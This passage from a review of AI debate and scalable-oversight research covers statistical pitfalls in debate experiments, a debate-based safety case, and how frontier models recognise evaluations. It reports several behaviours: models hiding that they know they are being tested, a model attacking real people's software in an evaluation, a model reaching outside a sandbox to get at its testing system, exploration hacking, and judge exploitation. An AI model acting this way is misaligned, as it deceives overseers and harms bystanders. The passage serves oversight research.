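The benchmark lets researchers compare debate with methods that have no opponent, which is an improvement. One limitation, shared with earlier experiments, is that the systems defended wrong answers only because they were told to. The benchmark also needs questions with known answers and reports averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later versions also look at a method's worst scores, because a single harmful output could matter more than the average.

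### Other choices that change the verdict

Hiding information from the judge makes it easier for debate to look useful. The 28-point gain in the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues includes the benefit of debaters passing on facts that the judge could have had anyway.

Easy tasks have the opposite effect. If a method removes 40% of a judge's errors, a judge who is right 60% of the time without help gains 16 percentage points, while one who is right 95% of the time gains two. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no difference between two and four turns of debate, but they note that in theory extra turns should help only on harder problems. Easy problems may also explain why debate training has produced conflicting results on mathematics.

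Null results also depend on how much effort went into the debaters. Michael and colleagues found no benefit from AI debaters in 2023, but Khan and colleagues found a large one a few months later after choosing the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the later team had made the models good enough at debating "that you could start to see some results". A null result from a single set of instructions may therefore reflect those instructions rather than the method. But putting extra effort into only the new method biases the comparison in its favour, as happened in the code experiments, where the consultancy instructions were weak.

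Small samples make null results likely even when a method works. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experiment needs about 1,470 independent verdicts for each method. A comparison of two groups of 90 people, about the size of those in Carro and colleagues' study, can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. The sabotage study by Yudelson and colleagues had a similar problem. In a hypothetical test with 20 sabotaged and 20 clean pieces of code, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the gain they observed.

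Running many tests can produce false positives. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped GPT-3.5, one of four judges, with p = 0.037. If debate had no effect on any of the judges, four independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Multiplying the p-value by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.15. Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, so their p-value of 0.028 for debate is stronger evidence than an uncorrected 0.028 would be.

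Researchers can prevent some of this by fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, which is called preregistration when they also file the plan publicly. Wang chose two comparisons before running most of the judge-hacking experiments, so those comparisons deserve more weight than patterns noticed later. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues found in an unplanned analysis that paired arguments helped when the model's first answer was wrong, and a new experiment would have to confirm this. Less formally, Roger published a forecast that gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY questions if researchers trained the consultant. Because the forecast assumes this training, tests with untrained consultants cannot settle it.

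If 20 teams test a useless method, about one should get a significant result by chance. If only that team publishes, the method looks effective. Some null results on scalable oversight are public, including those from the two 2022 papers on debate, the test of suggested research questions by Recchia and colleagues, and the sabotage study. But we can't tell from these examples how many others remain unpublished.

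Which runs a project reports also matters. Kenton and colleagues reported that their debate runs failed until they limited the critic's words. If they had described only the successful runs, other developers would have had no warning that a small rule change could ruin training.

### One premise of a larger argument

A negative result can also matter less, or more, than it seems because of its place in a larger argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, sets out such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The argument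 has four premises:

1. Debate training has brought the system close to the best possible strategy in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first premise is about training. The prover barely changed in Guan and Hou's experiment, which is evidence against the premise, although their models were small. The premise would also fail if the system engaged in exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and describe it as a major gap. Experiments with untrained debaters provide little evidence about this premise, because nobody expects those debaters to play well.

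Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each end point. This process is too large to run, so the second premise requires debate to reach nearly the same answer with far less work. It also requires that answer to be true. Each requirement faces a separate problem, and solving one would not solve the other. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first because the full process would find an error that the debaters cannot. Biased judges threaten the second because the full process would repeat their mistakes at every end point.

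Some failures would make debate less useful without making it less safe. When an argument is unstable, prover-estimator debate gives no answer, so the developer gets fewer answers but instability does not produce false ones. The protocol may also give no answer when a true conclusion rests on research experience and has no step-by-step justification. A false conclusion with a convincing justification is more dangerous. For example, a debater could use "robust" in different senses in two sub-claims. Each sub-claim would be true by itself, and a judge who saw only one would not notice the switch. Prover-estimator debate does not catch this, whereas some protocols with cross-examination do.

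The third premise depends on debate continuing while the system is in use, so that a change in behaviour leads to retraining. The fourth premise depends strongly on the error rate. In a hypothetical case, the system takes 5,000 actions in one run and needs 20 bad ones to sabotage a project. If 0.1% of its actions are bad and they occur independently, the chance of at least 20 is about three in ten million. At 0.4%, it is 53%. A judge's blind spot that looks minor in an accuracy table could therefore make the safety case fail. This calculation may also understate the risk, because the system might plan its errors rather than make them independently.

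Buhl and colleagues also give a bound on the total harm over many decisions. Apart from constants, it is

ρk√T + ρεT

Here ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε is the error rate remaining after debate training. The first term grows more slowly than T, so its average per decision shrinks. The second term stays at ρε per decision however long the system runs, because further training against the same judge does not remove errors that the judge rewards.

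If one premise fails, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe. That doesn't show the system is dangerous, and the developer may have other evidence of safety. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", though they expect better techniques to make it much stronger. The argument also applies only where a few errors can't do great damage; otherwise, the last two premises no longer hold as written.

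### From laboratory models to frontier models

Many of the training experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The most capable models of 2026 are larger and, unlike those models, often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, states that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

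The 96% figure alone does not show whether the model could tell tests from real work, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose half of its tasks are tests. If it also suspects a test in 90% of real tasks, only 52% of its suspicions are right, and it would learn almost nothing from them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, 95% are right, and it could behave differently when watched.

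Counting how often a model mentions a test may also underestimate its awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can deceive and recognise tests might look harmless in them and act differently once in use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though bad behaviour remains informative. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned,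 on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A debater that recognises a test of scalable oversight and holds back makes the judge look more reliable than it is. This possibility weakens the evidence from failed attacks on a judge, but not from successful ones. Rewarding the debater for fooling the judge reduces the problem, since holding back then lowers its reward, but exploration hacking could still hide its ability to fool the judge.

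Tests can also undercount a model's bad behaviour. AISI calls the rates from its cheating monitor lower-bound estimates, because the monitor may miss cases. AISI's clearest example of cheating came from a faulty test that was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways around the problem and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing system. A set of tests that every model can solve honestly might never have revealed this. Similarly, the model trained by Lyu and colleagues exploited its judge only on hard problems.

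### Whether failures are steps towards a solution

People who agree about the individual results still disagree about what they imply. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, by then chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by looking for their disagreements. Yudkowsky expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or any similar ones, and Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

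The history of debate research gives some reason for optimism, since several failures had a specific cause that researchers could address. After finding the problem of obfuscated arguments, they designed a protocol to counter it, then found that the protocol depends on arguments being stable. However, researchers recognised most of the experimental failures because they knew the right answers, and they would often not know them when overseeing systems far more capable than people.

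Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions, which accuracy experiments do not test. An oversight method protects nobody if developers find it too burdensome to use. The opponent that made Opus 4.8 harder to fool on legal documents also made it reject a lot of sound work, so a company in a hurry might decide not to use the opponent.

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018 and later described obfuscated arguments with Barnes, is less optimistic about current methods than Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky might suggest the field is. In the summary of a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might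 do better if they do not all depend on the same assumption.

A few model generations may not take long. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano (2026) also wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

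These forecasts are personal judgements, and experiments on judges cannot confirm them. But they affect which negative results matter most. If better graders only have to work for a few generations, a method that eventually reaches a ceiling could still be valuable. After that, according to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People would then have to check alignment research done by AI, a task on which debate gave judges little or no help in the sabotage study.
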